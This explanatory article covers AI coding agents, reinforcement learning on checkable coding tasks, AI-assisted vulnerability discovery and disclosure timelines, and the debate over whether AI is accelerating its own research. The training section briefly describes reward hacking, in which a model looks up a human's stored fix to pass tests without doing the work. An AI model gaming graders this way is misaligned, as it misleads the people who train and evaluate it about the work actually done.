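# AI coding ability and its effects on software security and AI research

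## Coding agents, software flaws and how AI is developed

AI coding ability is the capacity of artificial intelligence systems to write, change, test and analyse computer programs. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and code and use them to generate new text. In 2024 they could finish short programming tasks, and by late 2026 they could finish many that take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this ability by time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's David Rein put the time horizon at about two hours in a September 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. In November 2026 METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks.

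The change particularly affects software security and AI research. Security specialists search code for flaws that an intruder could exploit, and an AI system that can work out what a program does can search for them too. AI researchers spend much of their time writing and running code, so models that code well may help develop their successors.

### How a coding agent works

A language model alone can produce text but cannot open files. A coding agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can read files and write, run and correct code. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, operates the tools. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the agent's working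 folder. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in the folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The loop stops when a reply contains no tool call.

UT Austin's lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals* give an example. A program crashes when someone runs a search with nothing typed in. The user asks the agent to make empty searches print "no results" and to leave all other searches alone. At the model's request, the harness searches the project for every mention of empty queries, then runs the tests that deal with them. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a known input and gives an error if the result is wrong. With the relevant code and the error message now in the prompt, the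 model writes an edit, and the harness saves it to disk. The model then has the harness display the changed lines, run two automatic checkers that look for common mistakes, and run all the project's tests in case the repair broke something elsewhere. If any tests fail, the harness adds the results to the prompt and the model tries again. Once everything passes, the model writes a closing message. A person still has to accept the change. In shared projects, the agent's work usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer merges or rejects.

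On long jobs, the prompt can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, because one request can set off hundreds of tool calls and each adds its output to the prompt. Bolin explains that when the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

An agent's results therefore depend on more than the model. The UT Austin slides cite an experiment by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, which kept the model fixed and reworked the harness. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The change that helped most was requiring the agent to run its checks before declaring the job done. Under the old harness, it would write a solution, reread it and stop.

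### Why code suits reinforcement learning

Running code is also important in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a minimal coding example, in which the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Three tests check that it returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. The reward is 1 if all three pass and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to read the code to grade it.

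Lambert contrasts writing a Fibonacci function with explaining opportunity cost. The explanation could be unclear or incomplete, and a program can't check for that by running it, so developers have to train a second model on human preferences and use its scores as the reward. Rein makes the same point about fiction and summaries, since it is hard to write code that verifies whether a story is good. Checkable tasks, whose results a program can score automatically, are the exception, but software has unusually many of them.

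Bug fixes need only a little more setup with this method. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at firms that build training tasks, report that the task is usually a copy of a real project at a point when some of its tests fail. The grader checks that those tests now pass and that the tests that passed before still do, which catches a fix that breaks something else. The task also has to be the right difficulty, because if all of 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, there is no contrast to learn from. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested retiring a task at a pass rate of around 70%.

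Building a task costs much more than scoring an attempt at it. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, and the company Mechanize estimates that training on each one costs about another $2,400 in computing. Much of the effort of building a task goes into preventing reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the work. For instance, a project's stored history may contain the later version in which a human fixed the bug, and a model can look up the fix there.

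Passing tests is also a coarse standard. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* that a pass-or-fail reward treats careful debugging the same as haphazard attempts that happen to work. In their method, the model compares its own attempts, and the better-conducted ones earn a small bonus that never raises a failure above a pass. This improved results for two mid-sized open models on standard bug-fixing benchmarks. Design is harder to grade because, as a researcher told Barber and Denain, many solutions may pass the tests while some make better engineering trade-offs.

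This is a reason to expect uneven progress, and there is some evidence of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures, with the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

### The life of a software flaw

Tests cover the behaviour that the people who wrote them thought of, and security flaws tend to fall outside it. A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use to break a security rule, for example to read another customer's records. A program with a vulnerability may still work correctly for every ordinary user. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the vulnerability.

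A software flaw arises when a programmer, or now a coding agent, writes it into a product. Once people install the product, anyone who discovers the flaw can exploit it, and the defenders do not know there is anything to repair. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such cases, describes what should happen next. A researcher finds the flaw and reports it to the vendor, customarily in confidence. The vendor confirms the report, ranks it against others, and develops and tests a patch, a code change that repairs the flaw. A public announcement follows, usually with an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Finally, the people who run the software install the patch.

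While the vendor works on a fix, every installed copy remains open to attack, and the main protection is that few people know about the flaw. That protection is weakening. Two flaws in PHP, the language behind a large share of websites, came to light in 2026. The security firm Wiz had found and reported both, and another firm, Calif, had independently found one of them with an OpenAI model (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*). Any attacker with a similar model might have done the same. Even a hint about a flaw can be enough to find an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found an exploit from knowing "roughly what it was about", when no public patch existed.

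Releasing the patch brings a different danger, because anyone can compare the old and new code to see what the vendor changed. Skilled people used to need some time to turn that change into an exploit. Silvanovich (2026), writing in *Policy and Disclosure* for Project Zero, Google's team that looks for software flaws, now calls zero time between patch and exploit "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". Under that model, attackers have the details of the flaw throughout the patch gap, the delay between a patch's release and its installation. This delay can have several stages. Willis (2025) notes that a chip maker may fix its driver long before device makers that use the chip pass the fix on to their customers. The flaw remains usable on each device until its owner installs the update.

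To hurry vendors, researchers publish the details of a flaw after a set period, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. This period was commonly 90 days. Project Zero will cut it to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The AI company Anthropic, which also reports flaws that its models find, will move to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest from January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the old norms were based on the assumptions that people would write fixes at human speed and that a second party would rarely find the same bug. Shorter deadlines carry a risk, which vendors raised with Project Zero, that publication will reveal a flaw to attackers before a fix is ready. Project Zero is therefore shortening its deadline in steps.

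Secrecy also makes it harder to get patches installed. Under OpenAI's plan for critical flaws, which Zorz describes, software distributors, hosting companies and security vendors learn of a flaw before the public patch so that they can prepare defences. Maintainers make the final decision on who is told early. Each extra recipient can protect more users but also increases the risk of a leak.

### How AI models improve

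Developers make models more capable mainly by using more computation to train them, known as training compute, or by finding methods that get more capability from the same amount. The second approach is usually called algorithmic progress, though better training data may account for much of it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, multiplies training compute by the efficiency gain to get "effective compute". If a developer uses four times as much training compute as before and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

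Training compute depends largely on money and chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. The best guess in an Epoch AI essay is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

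*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research cycle that produces better methods into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that a stricter filter on the training data would help. The team writes the filter, trains one small model with it and one without, and compares them. If the model trained with the filter performs better, the team tries the filter on larger models, since gains at small scale can vanish. If the gains hold, the team uses the filter in the next main training run and draws on the results to decide what to try next.

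Those trials use experiment compute, and they account for a large part of developers' compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, generating data, models that were never released and other research. The estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies, but final runs were a minority of the spending at all three.

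Coding ability helps most directly at the design stage of this cycle, where researchers write and debug the code for an experiment and prepare its data. It also helps them run experiments across many machines, then chart and compare the results. It affects the choice of ideas less directly, although Chan and colleagues cite an early study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. An experiment that needs a week of computing still needs a week even if an agent writes the code in ten minutes, unless the agent also finds a way to make the run more efficient.

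### Recursive improvement

If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more, the process is recursive improvement. The term covers very different situations. Chan and colleagues describe a range from using AI to suggest hypotheses up to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every part of the work, and it helps to mark three degrees along it:

- **AI assists researchers.** A person has the idea, asks an agent for the code, checks it and decides what to do with the result.
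- **AI does most of the work under human direction.** Agents write, run and analyse experiments and propose new ones, while people set the goals, allocate the compute and review what comes back.
- **AI runs the whole cycle.** Agents also choose the questions, divide up the experiment compute and decide what goes into the next model, which then takes over the research.

Feedback is possible at every degree of automation, but human time limits it less at each higher degree. At the middle degree, people may shift towards checking that agents have designed and run experiments correctly, and this review can become the slowest step.

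Coding has moved along this range faster than the rest of research. Chan and colleagues report that AI generated half of new code at Google, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Neither report measures how much research sped up, though METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period to October 2025.

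Code is only one of the things AI research needs, so how much does coding ability speed it up? And in software security, does that ability help defenders, who have to patch every machine, or attackers, who need to find only one unpatched machine?

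## The case that AI will keep speeding up its own development

Some people think that coding ability already speeds up AI research a great deal, and that the effect will grow. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been "advancing drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, with "no clear bottlenecks in the way". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, has moved in the same direction. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will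 probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Most people who hold this view find it alarming, and several want such a slowdown.

### From writing code to faster research

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) argues that models have automated a major component of AI development, because they now write so much of the code and increasingly test and check it too. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's figure that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern" that can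 carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than these measures of activity, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

Better models then take on more of the work. With each release, Anthropic gives its model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, so gains this large are unlikely in a real training run, but the rise from threefold to 52-fold came on the same task. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) also reports that, by Anthropic's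 measure, Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

People still choose most of the research directions, and that may be the part that matters most. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and agents are good at this. Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where an AI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours even though there is little evidence that AI can pose deep new questions. Mathematicians would miss that ability, because they want new concepts as well as proofs. AI developers mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, which they can test directly. An agent that keeps trying plausible changes is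 therefore more useful to them than to mathematicians. The comparison is weaker where trials need a lot of computing, since testing a training method can occupy many chips for days, while checking most proofs takes a computer little work.

Anthropic goes further and argues that progress would still accelerate, and the gains would compound, even if Claude never learned to choose good research questions. People would spend their time setting directions, and each would direct far more work. But if setting directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and agents do the other 95% instantly, the researcher can get through at most 20 times as much work. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic also cites this law and says that human code review has already become a bottleneck. To exceed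 that limit, models would have to take over some of the judgment as well. Anthropic thinks they may learn to do so, as they learned to explain jokes after failing at it for a time.

The last step in the argument is that no limit has appeared yet. Anthropic writes of the capabilities it can measure, "We have not yet seen that curve bend." Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks.

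### Working back from a doubling of progress

Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) makes the most detailed argument. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the unredacted version. She starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and works back to the labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match their output with it.

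AI assistance can speed up algorithmic progress, but it does not directly give a developer more chips. Suppose that training compute and better algorithms each normally double effective compute once a year, for two doublings in total. To get four doublings while training compute still supplies one, algorithms must supply three, so algorithmic progress has to run three times as fast. In general, if algorithms supply a share s of normal progress, doubling the overall rate requires algorithmic progress to run (1 + s)/s times as fast, which is 3 for s = 1/2 and 2.5 for s = 2/3. Cotra puts the figure at perhaps 2.5 to 3, then uses 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

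Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour and experiment compute. Cotra combines them with a Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use to raise each input to a power and multiply the results. If the two inputs count equally, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same compute, making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

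Cotra raises this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. Developers normally offset the growing difficulty by hiring people and buying chips. When progress speeds up, the easy ideas run out sooner but the human workforce grows no faster, so AI has to make up the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that research input normally has to double every year to keep progress steady, and that algorithmic progress now runs 2.5 times faster. Input then has to double 2.5 times a year, with ordinary growth providing one doubling and AI the other 1.5. After three months, AI has to have raised input by a further factor of 1.3. Because research input grows only with the square root of labour, the labour uplift must rise by the square of that factor, from 6.25 to about 10.5. After six months it would have to be nearly 18.

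Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold. A tenfold uplift would help more than having ten times as many staff, because large teams lose time to coordination and some steps have to wait for others. Cotra writes that it is "as if every researcher at Anthropic is in a time warp bubble", living through ten days for each day outside.

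### How the answer moves

The result depends most on the first number. METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up within the measured doubling. The table shows the labour uplift that each figure implies under Cotra's formula, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find.

| Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | Labour uplift if algorithms supply half of normal progress | Labour uplift if they supply two-thirds |
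|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 25 | 16 |

A modest error at the start therefore becomes a large one at the end. The share s is also uncertain. If training compute grows fourfold a year, Epoch AI's interval of twofold to fiftyfold for yearly algorithmic progress would put s between one-third and about three-quarters. Doubling overall progress would then need a labour uplift of 16 at the lowest value of s and about 5.5 at the highest.

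There is also no firm reason to weight labour and experiment compute equally. A 2.5- to 3-fold speed-up in algorithmic progress needs an uplift of only about 4 to 5 if labour counts for two-thirds, but 16 to 27 if it counts for one-third.

The formula is a stronger assumption, because under Cobb-Douglas enough extra labour can always make up for scarce compute. Other formulas limit how much extra labour alone can speed up progress. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution (a measure of how well one input can replace another) of one-half, even unlimited labour could only double algorithmic progress, but doubling overall progress requires a factor of 2.5 or 3. So if AI labour did cause the doubling, scarce experiment compute must limit progress less than that formula implies.

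Cotra's argument also treats METR's measure, an Anthropic index built from benchmark scores, as a guide to effective compute. If Anthropic had put more of its training into the kinds of task the index contains, scores could have risen faster without research speeding up as much.

The same model produced a much lower estimate a few months earlier. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* started from an estimate that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive and concluded that overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. Cotra's formula gives nearly the same result: the square root of 1.6 is about 1.26, and if algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, the total speeds up by a factor of 1.18. Todd's 1.6 was discounted from what staff reported, because developers in an earlier METR study had overestimated how much AI helped them.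 Cotra starts from measured progress and arrives at a figure close to the undiscounted reports, so the two disagree mostly about which measurement to trust.

The measured speed-up surprised even forecasters who expected fast progress. Less than three months before, the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

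### Whether one doubling leads to another

Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that even a one-time increase in the pace of AI research would bring superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029, but sees no strong reason for the acceleration to stop there. If current models can double the pace without being generally capable, better ones might speed it up fourfold and then eightfold.

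Under Cotra's formula, a fourfold speed-up of overall progress needs a labour uplift of about 30 to 49, compared with 6 to 9 for a doubling. These figures again do not account for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic staff typically reported an uplift of about 4 in March, so such growth is conceivable if their reports are roughly right. But the uplift has to keep rising just to hold the doubled pace, so better models will bring a second doubling only if they raise researchers' output faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

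### Stronger models that the public cannot use

Proponents think that public models understate the pace of progress, because developers use stronger ones internally before release. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a steady rate of progress with a single jump at Mythos. He thinks this reading is untenable once Anthropic's recent internal models are included, which also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies get more from the same model than outside users do because they can run it with far more computing power.

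If a company always released its models six months late, the public would see the same curve, with the same slope, six months late. Public models hide an acceleration only if it began within the delay or if the delay is growing. An analyst who dates older models by their public release and newer ones by their first internal use will also find a speed-up even if there was none, because the change of method shortens the apparent time between models.

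### What would change their minds

Anthropic thinks the trend is unlikely to stall, but it describes two ways this could happen. More compute and data might not give AI the judgment of a great researcher, in which case progress would have to wait for a new idea as significant as the transformer. Or the supply of chips, electricity and data links could become the limit. Either would appear as a slowdown in the trends that the company tracks.

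Other findings would weaken the claim that AI is causing the acceleration, even if the measurements hold. Todd thought the jump at Mythos was most likely due to chance, perhaps with Anthropic catching up after a lag, or to an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not keep repeating. Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend, and looking for better estimates of uplift. Lorica reports that METR has since become confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Most of the evidence that AI is the main cause is still redacted, and publishing it could shift opinion either way.

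The forecast by Lifland and colleagues also depends on when the speedup happened. If AI was already speeding up its own development by 1.2 times in May, their model forecasts slower progress, because the speedup must then have grown more slowly to reach 1.7 times in November. Mowshowitz (2026) is more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*, which gives a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 a somewhat under 50% chance and worries that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slows development down and nothing close to such a system exists by the end of 2028.

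That condition could make the view hard to test. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive improvement. If governments adopted them, or developers held back on their own, slow progress in 2027 and 2028 would be weak evidence of how fast AI could have improved itself.

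## The case that compute, judgment and slow real-world work will limit the speed-up

Other researchers accept that AI writes most of the code at the leading developers but expect it to speed up progress much less than that share suggests. They argue that research includes many steps AI does not speed up, that AI training has favoured tasks a computer can score, and that organisations take a long time to put inventions to use.

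The best-known holders of this view are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They think it may transform the economy, but they reject the idea of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep rising quickly while people and organisations set the pace of social change. Narayanan and Kapoor are less certain about recursive improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a future break with the past, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example.

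Researchers at Epoch AI make the narrower claim that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, who used to work at Epoch, sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store by next year.

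The futurist Ramez Naam borrows the argument from the economics of innovation that ideas get harder to find as a field advances. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback loop in which better AI helps improve AI further would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress very fast compared with nearly any other technology.

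### Steps that AI does not speed up

Under Amdahl's law, if one part of a job takes a share p of the time and becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/k) times faster.

Suppose coding takes 16 hours of a researcher's 40-hour week, or 40%, and an agent makes it ten times faster. The coding now takes 1.6 hours and everything else still takes 24, so the week's work takes 25.6 hours and the researcher is about 1.56 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the other 24 hours would remain, so the speed-up can't exceed 40/24, or about 1.67 times.

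Making the agent a hundred times faster instead of ten raises the overall speed-up only from 1.56 to 1.66 times. In their 2026 newsletter post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that if many hard bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that suit AI would speed up overall progress only a little.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Under Cotra's formula, doubling the pace requires a labour uplift of roughly six to nine times. A sixfold uplift is possible only if the steps AI doesn't speed up took at most a sixth of researchers' time before AI, and a ninefold uplift only if they took at most a ninth. So either AI now helps with far more than code, or something else caused part of the doubling.

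Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks experiment compute caused much of the company's speed-up. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to give them more chips for testing their ideas. Tadepalli estimates that counting this extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from the 80% in METR's report to less than half. If so, the pace of future progress depends heavily on how fast the company can keep adding chips.

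People who expect a larger speed-up reply that AI also helps with reading, analysis and planning. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents, which complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). Agents do not always help most with coding. If coding takes 40% of the time on a job and becomes ten times faster, while everything else becomes twice as fast, the whole job goes 1/(0.04 + 0.3) = 2.94 times faster, which is more than any improvement in coding alone could achieve.

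Researchers also shift their time toward work that has become faster. The Amdahl calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, but a researcher who can produce code quickly might test five versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which one to test. Under a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives coding a 40% weight, a tenfold gain in coding raises output by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, and output has no upper limit as coding improves. How close a laboratory gets to that figure depends on how well extra code can replace other work. If the five versions have to wait for the same chips, the speed-up will be closer to the Amdahl figure of 1.56.

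Narayanan doubts that AI will remove the limit by helping with more tasks. In a September 2026 note on a chart of automation at Anthropic, he argues that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, which leaves people with "interstitial tasks", the essential work between those tasks that is hard to write down. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. AI compresses the execution layer, but they think deciding and delivering resist automation in a way that better models alone will not overcome. Proponents of rapid acceleration disagree most directly on this point, because they expect models to learn much of the deciding as well.

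There may also be bottlenecks that nobody has noticed. The AI as Normal Technology post gives two past examples. The importance of good training tasks for reinforcement learning became clear only once such tasks proved useful, and the need for more power infrastructure became clear only once companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. On this argument, METR's failure to find an obvious bottleneck at Anthropic is only modest evidence that none exists. But anyone can predict an unknown bottleneck at any time, and developers have so far responded to both of the past bottlenecks by spending more money.

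More output from each researcher may not speed up the field's progress. Narayanan points to a "production-progress paradox" in science, where individual productivity has risen while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if researchers all use similar models and their ideas converge. He suspects it is too early to tell whether this will affect AI companies.

### Training on checkable tasks

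A bug fix can be scored quickly for reinforcement learning, but the value of a research question may take months to become clear. Researchers often have to backtrack or try something unconventional along the way. Models may therefore keep improving at carrying out experiments without improving as much at choosing them. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of work.

Some evidence supports this view. In the Epoch AI study where progress sped up on three of four measures, the exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on such conditions. If so, gains may not carry over even to unfamiliar kinds of programming. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended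 AI research?* (2026) reports that agents did all the engineering for two projects but made little progress on the research questions. In Owen and Bye's test, the best attempts achieved 15% of the gain from a method that people had devised.

An automatic score can also mislead. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss methods, such as the transformer, that help only at large scale. An agent that tested thousands of ideas on small models could discard such a method because it scored badly. To avoid this, someone has to judge which ideas to test at large scale, or the company has to pay for many expensive trials.

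Kapoor and Narayanan accept that part of AI research is easy to check. Companies already use agents productively to make existing systems faster and cheaper. The two expect quick progress there, but they do not think it will lead to broad recursive improvement.

The best reply, from Anthropic and Patel, is that AI research advances largely through changes that agents can try and test directly. Skill at checkable tasks may also transfer to other work. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra suggests that after ten million practice runs on video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer or machine-learning engineer. Those numbers are hypothetical, and nobody had measured such an effect.

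Models have made some progress on judgment. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, it rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff still found none of the designs useful. Some people who expect very fast progress agree that models lack important abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but says that gaps in models' basic ability to learn make them less productive and are a reason today's models cannot do all white-collar work. Patel thinks developers may close these gaps.

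### Slow adoption

After a method is invented, it still has to be put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan gives a coding example in a slide deck also called *AI as Normal Technology*, where language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the innovation, and diffusion begins when people use the editor to make simple apps. The stages run on different timescales. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind what the technology can do.

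In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Kapoor and colleagues want faster trials and think institutions can shorten the delay, though a better model does not remove it.

Narayanan thinks the outside world also limits how fast AI itself can develop. An agent that books travel, for example, will meet cases its developers did not foresee. It can learn to handle them, but he told Cotra that this learning will often have to happen on real tasks in real organisations. That takes time, and people may not want an unreliable agent to practise on them. Mistakes also do more harm in some uses. A user can throw away a bad research summary, but a shopping agent may already have spent the money.

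Software engineering is a useful test because AI is especially good at it and few regulations limit its use. Narayanan and Kapoor find little sign of mass layoffs caused by AI. New York State asks companies that report mass layoffs to say whether AI played a part. In the rule's first full year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none said it had. By late May 2026, one company had, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But Narayanan and Kapoor note research suggesting that AI reduces employment mainly through slower hiring, so these figures are good evidence against sudden mass replacement but weak evidence about the total effect on jobs.

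AI companies are an exception to slow adoption because they can use their own tools immediately. Anthropic says its staff copied snippets of code from chatbots in 2023 to 2025, then used agents that write entire files in 2025 and 2026. Udinmwen reports that computing for top researchers' coding agents costs as much as $23,000 a day. Adoption elsewhere can also be fast. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily AI use has more than doubled, although people can use a tool every day before their employer reorganises work around it.

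Cotra replied to Narayanan in 2025 that the slowest adopters determine when AI has changed every job, but not when it first has explosive consequences. A few companies could direct their best systems mainly at AI research and leave other uses until later. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed much of the learning has to happen through deployment. Davidson disagrees that a shortage of data, or a gap between laboratory and real-world performance, would stop the feedback loop.

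Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect the wider economy to change slowly, but a much weaker reason to expect slow research inside AI companies, unless their models need experience that only outside use can provide.

### How earlier claims have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor did not predict that models would stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned readers that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 was not a good reason to adopt their view. By the same reasoning, fast capability gains are not a good reason to abandon it, but this makes the view hard to test. Narayanan grants that the idea of a speed limit is too imprecise for a standard forecasting question. He proposes comparing whole worldviews against a set of indicators, with some human judgment.

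Their expectation of gradual effects has held up in software engineering so far. Narayanan says many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster. The forecast covers decades and is less than two years old, so it is too soon to judge.

The evidence is against Naam's claim in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration. Epoch AI had already found a speed-up on three measures in April, and METR published its estimate of a doubling at Anthropic six weeks after Naam wrote. His estimate of how strong the feedback is could still be right, because one doubling doesn't necessarily lead to another.

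Narayanan told Cotra in 2025 that it would be "really strong evidence", enough to change his views substantially, if AI companies deferred to AI in very broad areas, with systems working at the level of a team leader, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Anthropic's reports that Claude writes most of the company's code and leads a growing share of its research partly meet that description. But in his 2026 note, Narayanan stresses that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart is still at 0%, and predicts that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs would cause no sudden break. This position leaves less room for evidence from inside the companies to persuade him than his 2025 answer did.

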